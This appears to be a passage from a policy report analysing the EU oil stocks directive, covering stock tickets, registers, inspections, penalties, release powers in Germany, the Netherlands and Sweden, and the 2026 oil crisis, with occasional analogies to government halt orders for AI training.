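XEOS should make approval faster and give both governments the same information about each arrangement, but it doesn't change the law. Each state can still decide how much oil may go abroad, for how long and on what terms. In April 2026, almost three years after the launch, Squire Patton Boggs still found differences in whether states allow tickets, how they regulate cross-border storage and whether they recognise stocks held elsewhere. XEOS can't settle these policy disagreements. Settling them would require a common list of permitted conditions in the directive.

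Oil outside the EU doesn't count towards the directive's minimum. The European Union's *EU preparedness 2025-2026* (2025), which charts each state's emergency stocks, leaves out the oil that Ireland keeps in Northern Ireland.

### Whether tickets make a country safer

Supporters of tickets say the law should use oil that already exists. A refiner with more stock than it needs can earn money from the surplus, and an importer without tanks can stay in business. Giammattei also pointed out that emergencies had required the use of compulsory reserves only three times worldwide in 25 years, so buying and storing extra oil for such rare events is expensive. His company ran a ticket exchange, so he had an interest in saying this, but tickets do have a cost advantage. That advantage depends on one tonne of diesel being as good as another, and a duty to stop computing may not be interchangeable in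 the same way.

The main objection to tickets is that they may add no oil. Suppose a refiner and an importer must each hold 100,000 tonnes, but the refiner keeps 150,000 for business reasons and the importer has only 50,000. If the importer buys the 50,000 tonnes it lacks, the country has 250,000. If it buys a ticket on the refiner's surplus instead, the country still has 200,000, which is just enough to meet the combined duty. Until the ticket expires, the refiner can't run down its surplus, which helps if the refiner had planned to.

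There is little evidence on the size of this effect. EU emergency stocks rose by about 5% after the directive, but that total includes both owned and ticketed oil. DECC (2013) reported concerns that Britain's system of directions to companies led to too little investment in storage. Tickets may have contributed, because a company that can rent a claim on someone else's oil has less reason to build tanks, but the concerns were about the whole system. Stocks can still grow where companies trade tickets. Australian fuel suppliers may trade tickets, each for one litre of diesel, and they increased their diesel stocks over two years to meet their obligation, according to Argus Media's *Australian firms raise gasoil stocks to meet obligation* (2026). Suppliers report their stocks every Tuesday and Friday, and only ten have a diesel duty, so officials can follow the trade closely.

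Double counting, in which both the country storing the oil and the ticket buyer's country count it towards their reserves, was once a serious problem. The IEA put the discrepancies at 10% to 20% of all emergency stocks in Europe in 2003–2004. The 2017 evaluation found that states still double-counted 1% to 6% of the stocks held abroad. Because these percentages have different bases, they don't give an exact measure of the improvement, which is probably larger than they suggest. If a tenth of Europe's stocks were abroad, 6% of them would be only 0.6% of the total.

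Better reporting is the likely reason. Each state now declares both the stocks it holds abroad and the stocks it stores for other states, and the two sets of figures should match. The monthly form described by the IEA (2026) has a separate table for oil held as tickets for other countries, listed by beneficiary. Comparing these figures reveals oil that two countries both claim, but only national stock registers and inspections can show whether the oil is there.

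It is harder to judge whether a country could get its oil back from a host that was also running short. The directive forbids the host to block the transfer, but a government facing empty filling stations might block it anyway, and a court case would take far longer than the shortage. The 2017 evaluation relied only on opinions, including those of the oil company Total and the trade body FuelsEurope, which said that unclear cross-border rules made stocks less accessible.

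The law also protects ticketed oil less than it protects specific stocks. Because the seller owns the ticketed oil, that oil lacks the unconditional immunity from creditors that specific stocks have. If the seller goes bankrupt, the buyer's country must immediately remove the oil from its reported total, even if the buyer is financially sound.

Some tickets also cover products of little use in an emergency. Lubricating oils may count towards the duty, and Lubes'n'Greases named Italy and Britain, then the two largest ticket markets, as countries that accepted them. A ticket on lubricants costs a fuel importer little and helps it comply, but lubricants can't replace diesel in a shortage.

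Tickets therefore work best for temporary gaps, such as the importer's missing 3,000 tonnes. A drafter could cap the share of a company's duty that tickets may cover and require an agency to take on whatever else a small firm can't store. Tickets should last at least a quarter and be for the fuel the buyer sells. For oil abroad, the law could set a lower cap and allow tickets only in countries that are unlikely to face the same shortage at the same time. That would rule out some of the most convenient neighbours, which often depend on the same pipelines and ports.

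## Checking that the stocks exist

A company that buys a ticket has to trust that the seller's oil is in the tank, and the state that counts the ticket has to trust both companies. The oil stocks directive supports that trust with company reports, a national register, monthly returns to the European Commission, inspections and reviews of whole countries. Most of these measures are paperwork, but someone has to go to the depot to find out what a tank contains.

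### Company reports and the national register

Officials first rely on companies' own reports. They can compare a firm's reported sales and imports with customs and tax records, which is a good way to catch a company that understates its business to reduce the stocks it must hold. The stocks themselves are harder to check, because oil that stays in a tank produces no invoice or customs declaration.

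Each state must keep a continually updated register of the emergency oil held for its benefit. The register lists the depot or refinery, the quantity, the owner and the type of product. A separate register covers all specific stocks on the state's territory, including those that belong to other states. If the Commission requests a full copy of either register, the state must send it within 15 days but may leave out sensitive details of where the oil is.

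A register can be accurate and still list oil that a government could not use. The Council of the EU required an entry for the owner but not for the owner's creditors, so oil that a company has pledged to a bank looks the same as oil that nobody else has a claim on. States must prevent such obstacles, which they cannot do without knowing about them. The directive's preamble says oil should not count if its owner faces "a significant risk of enforcement proceedings", whereas Article 12 excludes it only after a seizure or insolvency. A national law could close this gap by making companies declare every loan secured on their emergency oil.

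Working stocks raise a similar problem because each site needs a minimum amount of oil to keep running. A drafter could require the register to list that minimum so that officials know how much oil they can release.

### Monthly returns to the Commission

Each country sends the Commission a monthly summary of its emergency stocks, measured in days of net imports or consumption. The summary shows whether the country as a whole has enough oil, but not which companies hold too little.

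States must hold the minimum "at all times", but the summary covers only the last day of the month. A company could sell 10,000 tonnes on the 2nd and replace them on the 30th without affecting the figures. Officials could prevent this by asking companies for daily stock levels or for the lowest level of the month.

The returns are also slow. States have 55 days after the end of each month to submit them, so the figures for 31 July were due by 24 September. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published its article on those figures on 12 November, 15 weeks after 31 July. That delay is tolerable when stocks change little from month to month, but not when governments are drawing them down. Such returns would be useless for supervising a halt to AI work, since a company could start and finish a training run between two of them.

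### Inspections and Commission reviews

The directive doesn't specify how often anyone must visit a depot. An inspector can measure the level in a tank, take a sample to check that the fuel meets current standards, and compare the results with the register.

Mixed tanks make the result harder to interpret. Suppose a tank should contain 30,000 tonnes of a company's own emergency oil, 10,000 tonnes reserved for another company under a ticket, and 10,000 tonnes of commercial stocks. If the inspector finds 45,000 tonnes, nobody has broken the law, because the company may use its commercial stocks as it likes. If the inspector finds 38,000, then 2,000 tonnes of emergency oil are missing, but the measurement can't show whose. The law should therefore specify who bears the loss. Deducting it from the stock of the company that runs the tank would be sensible, since that company controls the oil.

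A country's inspectors cannot check oil stored abroad unless the host country cooperates. In May 2025, 12% of the EU's emergency stocks were in a member state other than the one that counted them, according to Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks statistics* (2025). The share was 50.3% for Belgium, 87.6% for Luxembourg and 93.6% for Malta. Six countries, including Poland and Greece, kept all their stocks at home. Even with the XEOS platform, Malta depends almost entirely on other countries' officials to check that its stocks exist.

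The Commission can also review a country's emergency preparedness and, if it sees fit, its stocks. Its reviewers may consult all relevant documents and enter every storage site. Once the Commission announces a review, the state has a week to disclose any storage locations it had withheld. In 2008, the Commission estimated that audits would cost €50,000 per country. At that rate, reviewing all 27 states would cost €1.35 million, which is very little for a reserve worth tens of billions.

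These reviews are good for finding an incomplete register or an emergency plan that wouldn't work. They are less likely to catch a company that borrows oil for a few days, because the state knows the reviewers are coming and national officials may accompany them. The Commission reports the outcome to the state and may share it with the Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives, but doesn't have to publish it.

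### Whether a fine exceeds the saving

Penalties vary by country. In Britain, breaking a direction is a criminal offence, while Bulgaria imposes fines. Solvay Sodi, which had a duty to hold 53,422 tonnes, was fined 26.7 million leva. That is almost exactly 500 leva (€256) a tonne, so the Bulgarian agency probably applied a fixed rate to each missing tonne.

To deter a company from breaking the rules, a fine must be more than the company saves by breaking them, and higher still if the company might not be caught. If a company saves €50 a tonne and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must be more than €200 a tonne. The table compares the Bulgarian fine with four estimates of the yearly saving. The estimate for a new terminal uses the building and filling costs reported by S&P Global Energy and leaves out staff costs.

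| What the company avoids paying for | Saving per tonne and year | Fine divided by saving | Lowest chance of detection at which the fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets at €1 a month | €12 | 21 | 5% |
| New terminal and oil, at 4% interest | €24 | 11 | 9% |
| Own stocks, company average in 2007 | €48 | 5 | 19% |
| Own stocks, importer borrowing at 7% | €62 | 4 | 24% |

In normal times, the Bulgarian fine would just about deter the importer in the last row, even if an authority visited each site only once every four years and had no other way to detect a breach. Solvay Sodi probably saved less than that importer, because heavy fuel oil costs less than the €600 a tonne assumed in that row.

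In a crisis the same fine may be too low. If the price of oil rises from €600 to €900 a tonne, a company that sells its emergency stock and buys it back after the price has fallen back gains €300 a tonne. That is more than the fine, so the company profits even if it is certain to be caught. A fine equal to the current market value of the missing oil would solve this, because it would rise with the profit from selling. The penalty for breaking an AI halt order needs the same care, since continuing may be most profitable just when the government wants companies to stop.

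### How the Commission has enforced the rules

The Commission can't fine a government itself. It first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline for compliance, and can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court can normally impose a financial penalty only if the state ignores an earlier judgment, but it can impose one sooner if the state never reported any national law to put a directive into effect.

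Many states missed the deadline of 31 December 2012 for transposing the oil stocks directive. *Spain and UK in trouble over oil stocks directive* (Hagry, 2015) reported that the Commission opened proceedings against 17 of them in January 2013 and had closed 11 by February 2015. The Commission sent reasoned opinions to Spain and the United Kingdom that month.

Cyprus was one of the states that reported no law at all. The Commission sent it a formal notice in January 2013 and a reasoned opinion in June, then decided on 20 February 2014, 13 months after the notice, to take it to court, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus taken to Court of Justice about oil reserves* (2014). Evripidou reported in *Cyprus in hot water with EU over oil stocks* that the Cypriot energy ministry put the necessary bill before parliament on the day of the decision. The threat of a court case may have hurried the ministry,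 though parliament still had to pass the bill.

Romania's case took longer because the Commission objected to the content of its rules. The Commission issued a reasoned opinion on 17 November 2016, partly over the use of emergency oil as collateral for loans, according to Agence Europe's *Romania called to order over implementation of Oil Stocks Directive*. Romania Insider's *EC sends Romania to court for breach of EU directives* (2018) reported that the Commission decided on 25 January 2018 to take the country to court. The deadline for transposition had passed more than five years earlier.

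Recorded cases about missing oil are rarer, and the clearest ones predate the directive. In April 2006 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to Belgium and Cyprus for holding too little oil and to Greece for sending its statistics late (European Commission, *Commission reminds Member States of their obligations concerning security oil stocks*, 2006). Belgium and Cyprus had received their first letters in July 2005 and Greece in October 2004, according to *Commissie wijst lidstaten op verplichtingen rond oliereserves*, a notice on the Dutch website parlement.com. Belgium was still well short in spring 2008, almost three years after its first letter, although its move to an agency explains part of the shortfall.

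When it proposed the directive, the European Commission (2008) acknowledged that the Court had never ruled a national system inadequate, but it thought that the number and nature of the infringement cases "cast strong doubts on current practices". The directive gave the Commission better data and the power to review stocks, but kept the slow procedure for making a government buy oil.

The Czech government took advantage of this in 2017. The country's stocks had been below the minimum since April and had fallen to 87 days. In June the government refused to spend almost a billion koruna (just under €40 million) on refilling them, according to a law firm's note, Noerr's *Czech Republic* (2017). The finance ministry argued that the shortfall came from limited operations at the country's two refineries and would disappear by the end of the year. The state went on paying 50 million koruna a year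 for storage space it wasn't using. Borrowing the billion at 3% interest would have cost only 30 million a year. But the government would have had to find the whole sum at once, while any penalty was years away and might never be imposed.

### The 13 states below their minimum in July 2026

The EU held 103.5 million tonnes of emergency stocks in July 2026, according to Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026). This was 4.2% less than a year earlier, and stocks had been falling since March. They were still above the low of 101.1 million tonnes reached in June 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The July total included 43.7 million tonnes of crude, 36.5 million of diesel and similar fuels, and 9.8 million of petrol.

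The Croatian public broadcaster HRT used Eurostat data to report that 13 states were below their minimum that month. *Krizne naftne zalihe u Hrvatskoj u srpnju ispod minimuma EU-a* (HRT, 2026) gives figures for the five states with the lowest stocks, all of which must hold 90 days of net imports.

| State | Days of net imports, July 2026 | At the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 75 | Above the minimum (92 days in January) |
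| Malta | 76 | Met the minimum |
| Italy | 77 | Met the minimum |
| Bulgaria | 78 | Below the minimum |
| Cyprus | 78 | Below the minimum |

Thirteen states below the minimum is far more than usual. Eurostat counted three in January 2024, five in October 2024 and three in May 2025. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg emergency oil stocks to last 3 months* reported that 19 states were above the minimum in June 2022, so at most eight were below it.

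Article 20 lets a state fall below the minimum temporarily after an authorised release, and the Commission then sets a reasonable period for refilling. Italy's shortfall is probably allowed under this rule. Italy held about 76 million barrels and contributed 10 million to the IEA's collective action in March, according to Euronews (2026). If it started with exactly 90 days and had delivered the full amount by July, it would have had about 78 days left, close to the 77 that HRT reported.

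The yearly recalculation complicates the comparison, because the July figures use imports from 2025 and the January figures use those from 2024. A state whose imports rose can drop below 90 days without losing any oil. Croatia fell from 92 days to 75. Its daily net imports would have had to grow by 23% in a year to explain the whole fall, so it had probably drawn on its stocks as well.

Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Ireland and Latvia were already short at the start of the year, before the collective action. The action can't excuse the shortfall they already had, which was a breach unless they were still refilling after an earlier authorised release. Ireland may have had more oil than the figures show, since its stocks in Northern Ireland don't count. Bulgaria and Cyprus were still short in July, and the other three may have been. Between eight and eleven of the 13 states short in July therefore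 fell below their minimum during 2026, and authorised releases are the most likely reason for most of them.

The ranking is also a poor guide to how much oil each country had within reach. Commercial stocks made up 54.9% of Croatia's total in July, so its total was more than twice its emergency stocks. Malta and Cyprus reported no commercial stocks. Some of the EU-wide fall may have been only a reclassification, because when a government lowers a company's stock duty, some of that company's emergency stocks become commercial stocks before any oil leaves the tank.

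## Writing the power to release stocks

A government can release emergency oil either by lowering the amount of oil a company must hold or by having an agency sell stocks it controls. Lowering the requirement legally counts as a release even if no oil leaves the tank. Article 20 of the oil stocks directive permits both methods and leaves national law to decide who signs the release order, who receives the oil and what they pay.

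### What Article 20 requires

States must be able to release some or all of their emergency stocks quickly in a "major supply disruption". They must also be able to restrict consumption, for example by giving some users priority, and must have a contingency plan ready at all times. The Council of the EU defined this as a substantial and sudden drop in supply to the EU or to one member state. It gave no percentage, so someone has to judge whether a drop is large enough.

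The procedure for going below the minimum depends on the situation.

| Situation | Who decides | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| The IEA has decided on a release | The state | Notify the Commission immediately |
| Supply is in difficulty, but the IEA has not decided on a release | The Commission, after consulting the Coordination Group | Propose a quantity and wait for authorisation |
| The case is particularly urgent, or the crisis is local | The state | Release only what a first response needs, and report the amount immediately |

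The procedure without an IEA decision is the slowest. If a state asks for a consultation, the Commission must arrange it within four days, but Article 20 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The exception for urgent cases lets a state release some stocks before that decision. A country that lost its main pipeline could release a few days' supply at once and propose the rest to the Commission. According to the directive's preamble, high prices alone don't justify using the exception, but a gas shortage that forces power stations to burn oil can.

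The Commission has no power to order a release. Without an IEA decision, it can authorise only the quantities that governments have proposed. After an IEA decision, it should recommend releases to member states, including those outside the IEA, but the preamble calls a positive response only "appropriate". Euronews' *Who holds the keys to Europe's emergency oil reserves?* (2026) describes the Commission as a "central switchboard" and says national leaders control releases. Each country therefore needs a complete release power in its own law.

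### How an IEA decision takes effect

The IEA's Governing Board can agree on a collective action, but a storage company has no reason to release oil until a national authority acts. The IEA's *Oil Security Toolkit* explains that members must be ready to respond together but have substantial freedom in how they organise their stocks. German and Swedish law both list an IEA decision as a ground for release, so neither government has to prove a shortage at home. That could be difficult, because a collective action responds to the world market and some participating countries may still be well supplied.

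Dutch law shows the risk of tying a power to a particular treaty procedure. *Bevoegdhedenschema olie* (Ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a list of the country's emergency powers over oil, explains that the IEA treaty's original mechanism starts automatically when supply falls by 7%, and that a majority can outvote a member. The IEA later developed a more flexible procedure in which members agree on measures together, and since 1995 it has treated the two as equivalent.

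The Dutch minister may order companies to deliver oil once the treaty's emergency chapter is in operation. A collective action under the flexible procedure might not put it into operation, in which case the minister could lower stock duties but might be unable to order deliveries under this power. A drafter can avoid this problem by referring to any IEA decision to release stocks, as the directive does.

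### Release clauses in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden

Section 12 of the Bundestag's *Erdölbevorratungsgesetz* (2012), the German stockholding act, gives the economics ministry six grounds for a release:

- an actual or imminent disruption of energy supply
- a major drop in oil deliveries to Germany or another EU state
- an IEA decision
- solidarity with another IEA or EU member
- particular urgency
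- a local crisis

The ministry acts by ordinance, a legal rule that a minister can issue without a new act of parliament. It needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, only if the release lasts more than six months. The ministry must repeal the ordinance as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

The ordinance published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in March 2026 has only three short sections. It could be this short because the act had already settled who would receive the oil and at what price. The ordinance relied on the IEA ground, took effect the day after publication and was due to expire on 31 August, within the six-month limit.

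Once an ordinance has lowered the minimum, the act requires the agency, EBV, to sell the released oil at market prices. As a rule, EBV must offer it first to its members, taking account of how much each contributes to the agency's costs. Members can pass their share on to other members. If some oil remains, EBV can offer it to members again or hold a tender, in agreement with the ministry. Since the act was revised in 2012, releases can include crude as well as refined products, according to EBV.

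Giving members priority is fair because they pay for the reserve, but a hospital may need fuel more than the largest importer does. The ordinance can therefore authorise a federal office to make EBV supply particular customers, if this is necessary to provide the population or public institutions with vital goods or services. In a local crisis, the ministry can limit the release to individual depots.

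The Dutch act, as set out in the Eerste Kamer's *Regels inzake het aanhouden van voorraden aardolieproducten* (2012), is simpler. In an actual or threatened oil crisis, the minister may temporarily reduce the stocks that the agency, COVA, or an individual company must hold, and may limit the reduction to certain products. The minister may also order COVA or a company to bring oil stored abroad back to the Netherlands by a set date. The act doesn't define an oil crisis, so the minister can act quickly but has few legal limits.

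After hearing COVA's board, the minister can also give COVA binding instructions on how to use its stocks. The act doesn't give the minister this power over companies, so to make a company sell, the minister must use a separate act that implements the IEA treaty. Ten Dam and colleagues explain that this act lets the minister order delivery of a set quantity or take ownership of the oil.

Sweden has no stockholding agency, so every release depends on those required to hold stocks, mainly companies. According to the IEA's *Sweden's legislation on oil security*, the government may authorise a full or partial release after an IEA decision, after the Commission finds a serious disruption, in an urgent situation or in a local crisis. *Lag om ändring i lagen (2012:806) om beredskapslagring av olja* (Svensk författningssamling, 2019) defines a serious disruption much as the directive does.

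Sweden's Oil Crisis Act of 1975 obliges holders to release their stocks when ordered. A system in which companies hold the stocks can therefore compel a sale if the law provides for it. However, the act exists to help Sweden comply with the IEA treaty, so it is less clear whether the duty would apply in a purely local crisis. The IEA reports penalties of up to six months in prison for breaching stockholding obligations, expropriation orders or notification duties, but its list does not mention release orders. A drafter should state explicitly that the penalties also cover breaches of release orders.

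| | Germany | Netherlands | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Six grounds, including an IEA decision | An oil crisis or the threat of one | An IEA decision, a Commission finding, urgency or a local crisis |
| Who decides | Economics ministry | Minister | Government |
| Form of the act | Ordinance | Ministerial decision | Government decision |
| Parliamentary step | Bundesrat consent after six months | None in the release article | None in the IEA's account |
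| Who receives the oil | Usually the agency's members first | Not fixed, but the minister can instruct COVA | Presumably the companies' own customers |
| Price | Market price | Not fixed in the release article | None in the IEA's account |
| Time for delivery | Up to 90 days for products and 150 for crude | A date set by the minister for oil stored abroad | Soon enough to relieve the disruption |

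The German time limits govern how oil is stored and are not deadlines in a release order. EBV must store its oil so that all refined products can reach consumers within 90 days and all crude within 150, with up to 10% more time in exceptional cases for underground storage. This gives the ministry a minimum rate of delivery, which the more general Swedish requirement doesn't provide.

France and Ireland would need slightly different clauses because of how they hold their stocks. In France, each company keeps 10% or 44% of its quantity itself. A proportional release of 100,000 tonnes would therefore take between 10,000 and 44,000 tonnes from the companies and the rest from stocks held for the committee of the oil trade. Ireland's agency, NORA, would have to buy the oil under its tickets before it could sell it. Buying 30,000 tonnes at €900 a tonne would require €27 million at short notice.

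### Releasing 100,000 tonnes

Suppose a government wants to put 100,000 tonnes of diesel on the market, and an agency following the German procedure owns the oil. The ministry issues the ordinance, and the agency offers the oil to its members. They buy 80,000 tonnes, and the agency sells the other 20,000 by tender. At €900 a tonne, it receives €90 million in total.

The oil may still take weeks to arrive. A depot holding 100,000 tonnes that only just meets the German 90-day limit can deliver about 1,100 tonnes a day. Releasing 100,000 tonnes would therefore take three months from one such depot, or nine days from ten. The agency should decide where to draw the oil before it decides whom to sell it to. Crude takes longer because a refinery has to process it.

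An agency could also lend the oil. A refiner would take 100,000 tonnes now and return the same quantity on an agreed date, perhaps with a little extra as a fee. This would arrange the refilling in advance, but the agency would lose its oil if the refiner went bankrupt without having given security. Germany would have to amend its law to allow such loans, because the law requires released stocks to be sold at market prices.

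Suppose that companies hold the oil. As in the earlier example, they must store 2 million tonnes, or 25% of the previous year's sales. The government lowers the rate to 23.75%, which cuts the total they must store by 100,000 tonnes. A company with sales of 400,000 tonnes must now hold 95,000 tonnes instead of 100,000 and may sell the other 5,000.

This can work quickly, because the companies don't need a tender to find customers. But nobody has ordered them to sell. The 100,000 tonnes might end up like this:

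| What happens to the oil | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Companies sell it | 40,000 |
| Companies already had a surplus they could sell, so the lower duty changes nothing | 30,000 |
| The oil is working stock that refineries and depots need to keep running | 20,000 |
| Companies keep it because they expect higher prices | 10,000 |

These figures are invented, but each problem is realistic. Tickets can add a delay. If an importer meets part of its duty with a ticket, lowering the duty doesn't free the oil in the seller's tank until the ticket expires or the two companies end it early.

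Neither method guarantees the country another 100,000 tonnes to use. Buyers of the agency's oil might store it, or cancel an import of the same size. In a worldwide shortage, the cancelled cargo would probably go to another country, so the release would still help the world market. A government that needs the fuel at home should watch imports and commercial stocks as well as the quantity released.

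The government could make a release by companies as easy to measure as an agency's sale by reducing each company's stockholding duty only by the tonnes it shows it has delivered. An unwilling company could still refuse to sell. To compel it, the law needs a delivery order with a quantity, a deadline and a penalty larger than the profit from waiting. A halt order for AI would have to be compulsory in the same way, because a compute owner can already stop without the government's permission.

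### Compensation and claims from customers

A company that chooses to sell at the market price has little reason to ask for compensation, but the price may change before it has to refill. If it sells 5,000 tonnes at €900 a tonne, it loses €500,000 by refilling at €1,000 and gains €1 million by refilling at €700. The company takes this risk voluntarily when the government lowers its stockholding obligation. If the government instead issues a delivery order, it decides when the company sells and when it must refill, so the company has a stronger claim to compensation for a loss.

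An agency faces the same risk on a larger scale, but it can spread the loss over all fuel buyers through its levy. Requisition is more serious because the state takes ownership of the oil. Requisition without payment would be harder to defend than requiring companies to store oil at their own expense, which courts have accepted within limits. Austria's energy steering act, which JUSLINE reproduces, has sections on seizing energy supplies, controlling their use and compensating for financial loss. A statute should set the price or the valuation method in advance, since a dispute over value could otherwise delay delivery.

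Delivery orders can also make companies break their contracts. Suppose a wholesaler has 10,000 tonnes of diesel and has promised 8,000 to haulage firms. If the minister orders it to deliver 5,000 tonnes to ambulance services and farms, it will be 3,000 tonnes short. The German and Dutch release clauses don't mention claims from customers who don't get their diesel. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts or on general law, which may excuse a failure to deliver caused by a government order.

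The act should say that a company isn't liable for a loss it couldn't avoid while obeying a release order. The protection should not cover shortages that the company caused itself, for instance by selling its emergency stock before the order. Without such a rule, a cautious company might delay releasing the oil while it consults its lawyers.

### Protection from creditors

Section 5 of the German act bars creditors from seizing specific stocks in storage or in transit in Germany, which gives those stocks the immunity that the directive requires. The ministry can require EBV to designate its own refined products as specific stocks.

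The rest of EBV's oil has less protection. German law normally stops creditors from seizing property that a public body needs for its duties, but Section 6 removes this protection from all of EBV's property except specific stocks. The Bundestag probably wanted to give lenders some security. EBV can't become insolvent, so the danger is small, but a legislature that copied Section 6 without the ban on insolvency would take a much larger risk.

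The German act also covers oil that a depot in Germany holds for another EU state. If that state intends to use the oil for an Article 20 measure, creditors can't seize it and nobody can claim a right of retention. Without the second rule, a tank owner might refuse to hand over 20,000 tonnes until someone paid the rent. Unlike specific stocks, this oil is protected only once the state intends to use it for such a measure, so a creditor might seize it the month before.

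Dutch law requires holders to tell the minister as soon as a creditor seizes their emergency stock or they become insolvent. The warning lets the minister look for other oil, but it doesn't recover the seized oil. A good statute includes both a duty to warn and immunity from seizure, since immunity usually covers only part of a country's reserve.

### Refilling and rehearsals

When the Commission sets how long countries have to refill their stocks after a release, it consults the Coordination Group and must take the state of the oil market into account. If every country started buying as soon as prices eased, their purchases could push prices up again. A country replacing 100,000 tonnes would need about 3,300 tonnes a day over 30 days, but only 500 a day over 200 days.

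National law has to give companies or the agency the same period. In Germany, the ministry can issue an ordinance setting the date for meeting the full duty again. If the release ordinance simply expired, the full duty would presumably apply again the next day, even though EBV might not have the oil to meet it. The drafter of a release order should therefore include the refilling date, or at least say who will set it.

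The directive requires contingency plans but doesn't require anyone to practise them. The Dutch *Landelijk Crisisplan Olie* (2023) describes who does what in an oil crisis and lists possible measures, but leaves the responsible ministries to develop those measures further. In a 2026 reply to the Tweede Kamer, the government described four phases: alert, early warning, alarm, and the declaration of an oil crisis or emergency. These phases help officials prepare but don't show whether a depot can load lorries at the planned rate.

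A useful rehearsal would start with a draft release order on a Friday evening. Officials would find the person authorised to sign it, contact the depots, obtain offers from buyers and deliver a small quantity. Under German law, EBV may temporarily fall below its minimum of specific stocks when it replaces old fuel, so an agency could combine a rehearsal with a routine sale. Companies could test their contacts and orders without selling anything.

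Rehearsals could also reveal mistakes in the law. The Dutch stocks act gives the release power to the economics minister, but after a reorganisation of ministries, the crisis plan treats it as the climate minister's. Ten Dam and colleagues also point out that the rationing clause in the act implementing the IEA treaty still refers to old article numbers in another law, because the legislature forgot to update it in 2004. A court could probably work out what the legislature meant, but a company might use the error to cause delay by going to court. According to COVA's *Jaarstukken 2025* (2026), the Dutch government was due to consult on a planned revision of the stocks act in 2026. That revision could correct the first mistake, but correcting the second requires an amendment to the treaty act.

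### The power to restrict consumption

Releasing stocks adds to the fuel supply, and restricting consumption makes those stocks last longer. Suppose a country normally uses 60,000 tonnes of oil a day and loses 10% of its supply. A release of 100,000 tonnes would fill the gap of 6,000 tonnes a day for almost 17 days. If restrictions also cut normal consumption by 4%, the gap would shrink to 3,600 tonnes a day and the same oil would last nearly 28 days.

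Governments usually keep the power to restrict consumption in a separate law. The IEA's *Germany's legislation on oil security* distinguishes the stockholding act from the Energy Security of Supply Act of 1975, which provides a more general framework for emergencies. Under German rationing rules, purchase permits are valid for a fixed period and holders may not transfer them. Suppliers must deliver to anyone who presents a permit and pays, as far as they have stock. Sweden has had a general rationing act since 1978, and its energy agency must prepare plans both for limiting oil consumption and for releasing stocks.

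The Dutch powers require different levels of approval:

| Measure | Who decides | Royal decree needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a company to deliver oil | Minister | No |
| Take ownership of oil under the treaty act | Minister | No |
| Lower speed limits | Infrastructure minister, with the agreement of two others | No |
| Ban Sunday driving | Climate minister, with the agreement of two others | Yes |
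| Ration fuel | Government | Yes |

A royal decree is a formal government decision that the king signs. It takes more preparation than a minister's order, although in extreme urgency unwritten law allows the government to activate emergency powers without a royal decree. The Distribution Act normally requires parliament to pass a further law to keep the powers in force, but the government doesn't need that law if it rations fuel under the act implementing the IEA treaty.

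It is sensible that rationing and driving bans require a stricter procedure, because they affect millions of people who have no duty to hold stocks and may never have heard of the law. A delivery order affects a few companies that already report to the ministry. A halt order for AI would require its recipients to stop an activity, as a driving ban does, but the government could address it to a small number of known compute owners, as it does with a delivery order.

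Unlike a release, a restriction also needs rules on which uses may continue, who can grant exemptions and how officials will detect violations. Officials can easily check a ban on Sunday driving from the roadside, but the ban needs exceptions for ambulances, nurses and night-shift workers. A cut in deliveries to filling stations is easier to check from company records, but the stations then decide who gets the fuel unless there are rationing rules.

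The closest precedent for a halt order is in Sweden's Oil Crisis Act. The act allows orders that forbid companies to release their oil stocks or restrict how the stocks are distributed, as well as orders that require releases. The government might use this power to stop wholesalers from selling everything in the first week of a crisis. The companies would keep their oil and equipment, but they would have to turn away buyers and would lose income while the order lasted.

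## How the national systems performed in the 2026 oil crisis

European governments used their emergency oil in two separate crises in early 2026. Hungary and Slovakia acted first. Both depend on Russian crude from the Druzhba pipeline, and they probably released stocks because the pipeline was disrupted. On 9 March a European Commission spokeswoman confirmed that both governments had reported releasing some stocks and said this was unrelated to the Middle East, according to Коваленко (2026), in *European Commission*, a news report from Moldova. The oil stocks directive allows for local crises of this kind, and the notification procedure seems to have worked.

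The second crisis affected the whole world. War with Iran began in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Officials didn't treat this as a shortage at first. The Oil Coordination Group found on 4 March that there was no immediate risk to supply, and the IEA had no plans for a joint release of stocks because it saw a large surplus on the market.

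### From the March decision to the October pledge

The IEA soon changed its position. On 11 March its 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, a third of their 1.2 billion barrels of emergency reserves, according to Agence Europe's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 million barrels of oil*. The release was the agency's seventh collective action and its largest.

Estimates of the EU's share differ slightly. The Commission put it at about 20%, or 80 million barrels, in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission calls on Member States to coordinate measures to ensure oil security*. Index.vn's *EU oil reserves could cover roughly five months of demand* (2026) puts it at 23%, or 92 million barrels, from 20 member states. It also puts the worldwide shortfall at about 12 million barrels a day.

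An analyst at the data firm Kpler told Euronews in early April that oil from the collective release was reaching users at about 2.5 million barrels a day, so the 400 million barrels would last 160 days. At that rate, the release replaced only about a fifth of the missing oil.

*Europe doesn't know how much fuel it has* (Munster, Sapio and Lecca, 2026) reported that by late April airlines were grounding planes and officials were asking people to commute less. A memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran calmed the crude market in June, but fighting resumed in July and the strait was blockaded again. Europe had released 63 million barrels by July, according to IEA figures in S&P Global Energy.

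In autumn the main worry was diesel. On 2 October the EU said another release was possible, according to Euronews' *L'UE évoque une possible libération des réserves pétrolières sous pression américaine* (2026), whose headline mentions American pressure. Four weeks later, eleven EU countries promised 20.5 million barrels of diesel, according to Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026). They also urged the Commission to ensure that Europe had working refineries to make diesel and jet fuel.

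Crude became easier to buy in November, when exports from the Middle East recovered. Brent, the European benchmark, fell by more than 20% that month to about $92 a barrel, but diesel futures still cost nearly twice as much as at the start of the year. These prices come from *欧洲柴油短缺未解* (2026), an AI-generated market report from the Chinese financial site JRJ. The report also estimates that the war had added about €40 billion to Europe's bill for imported diesel in nine months.

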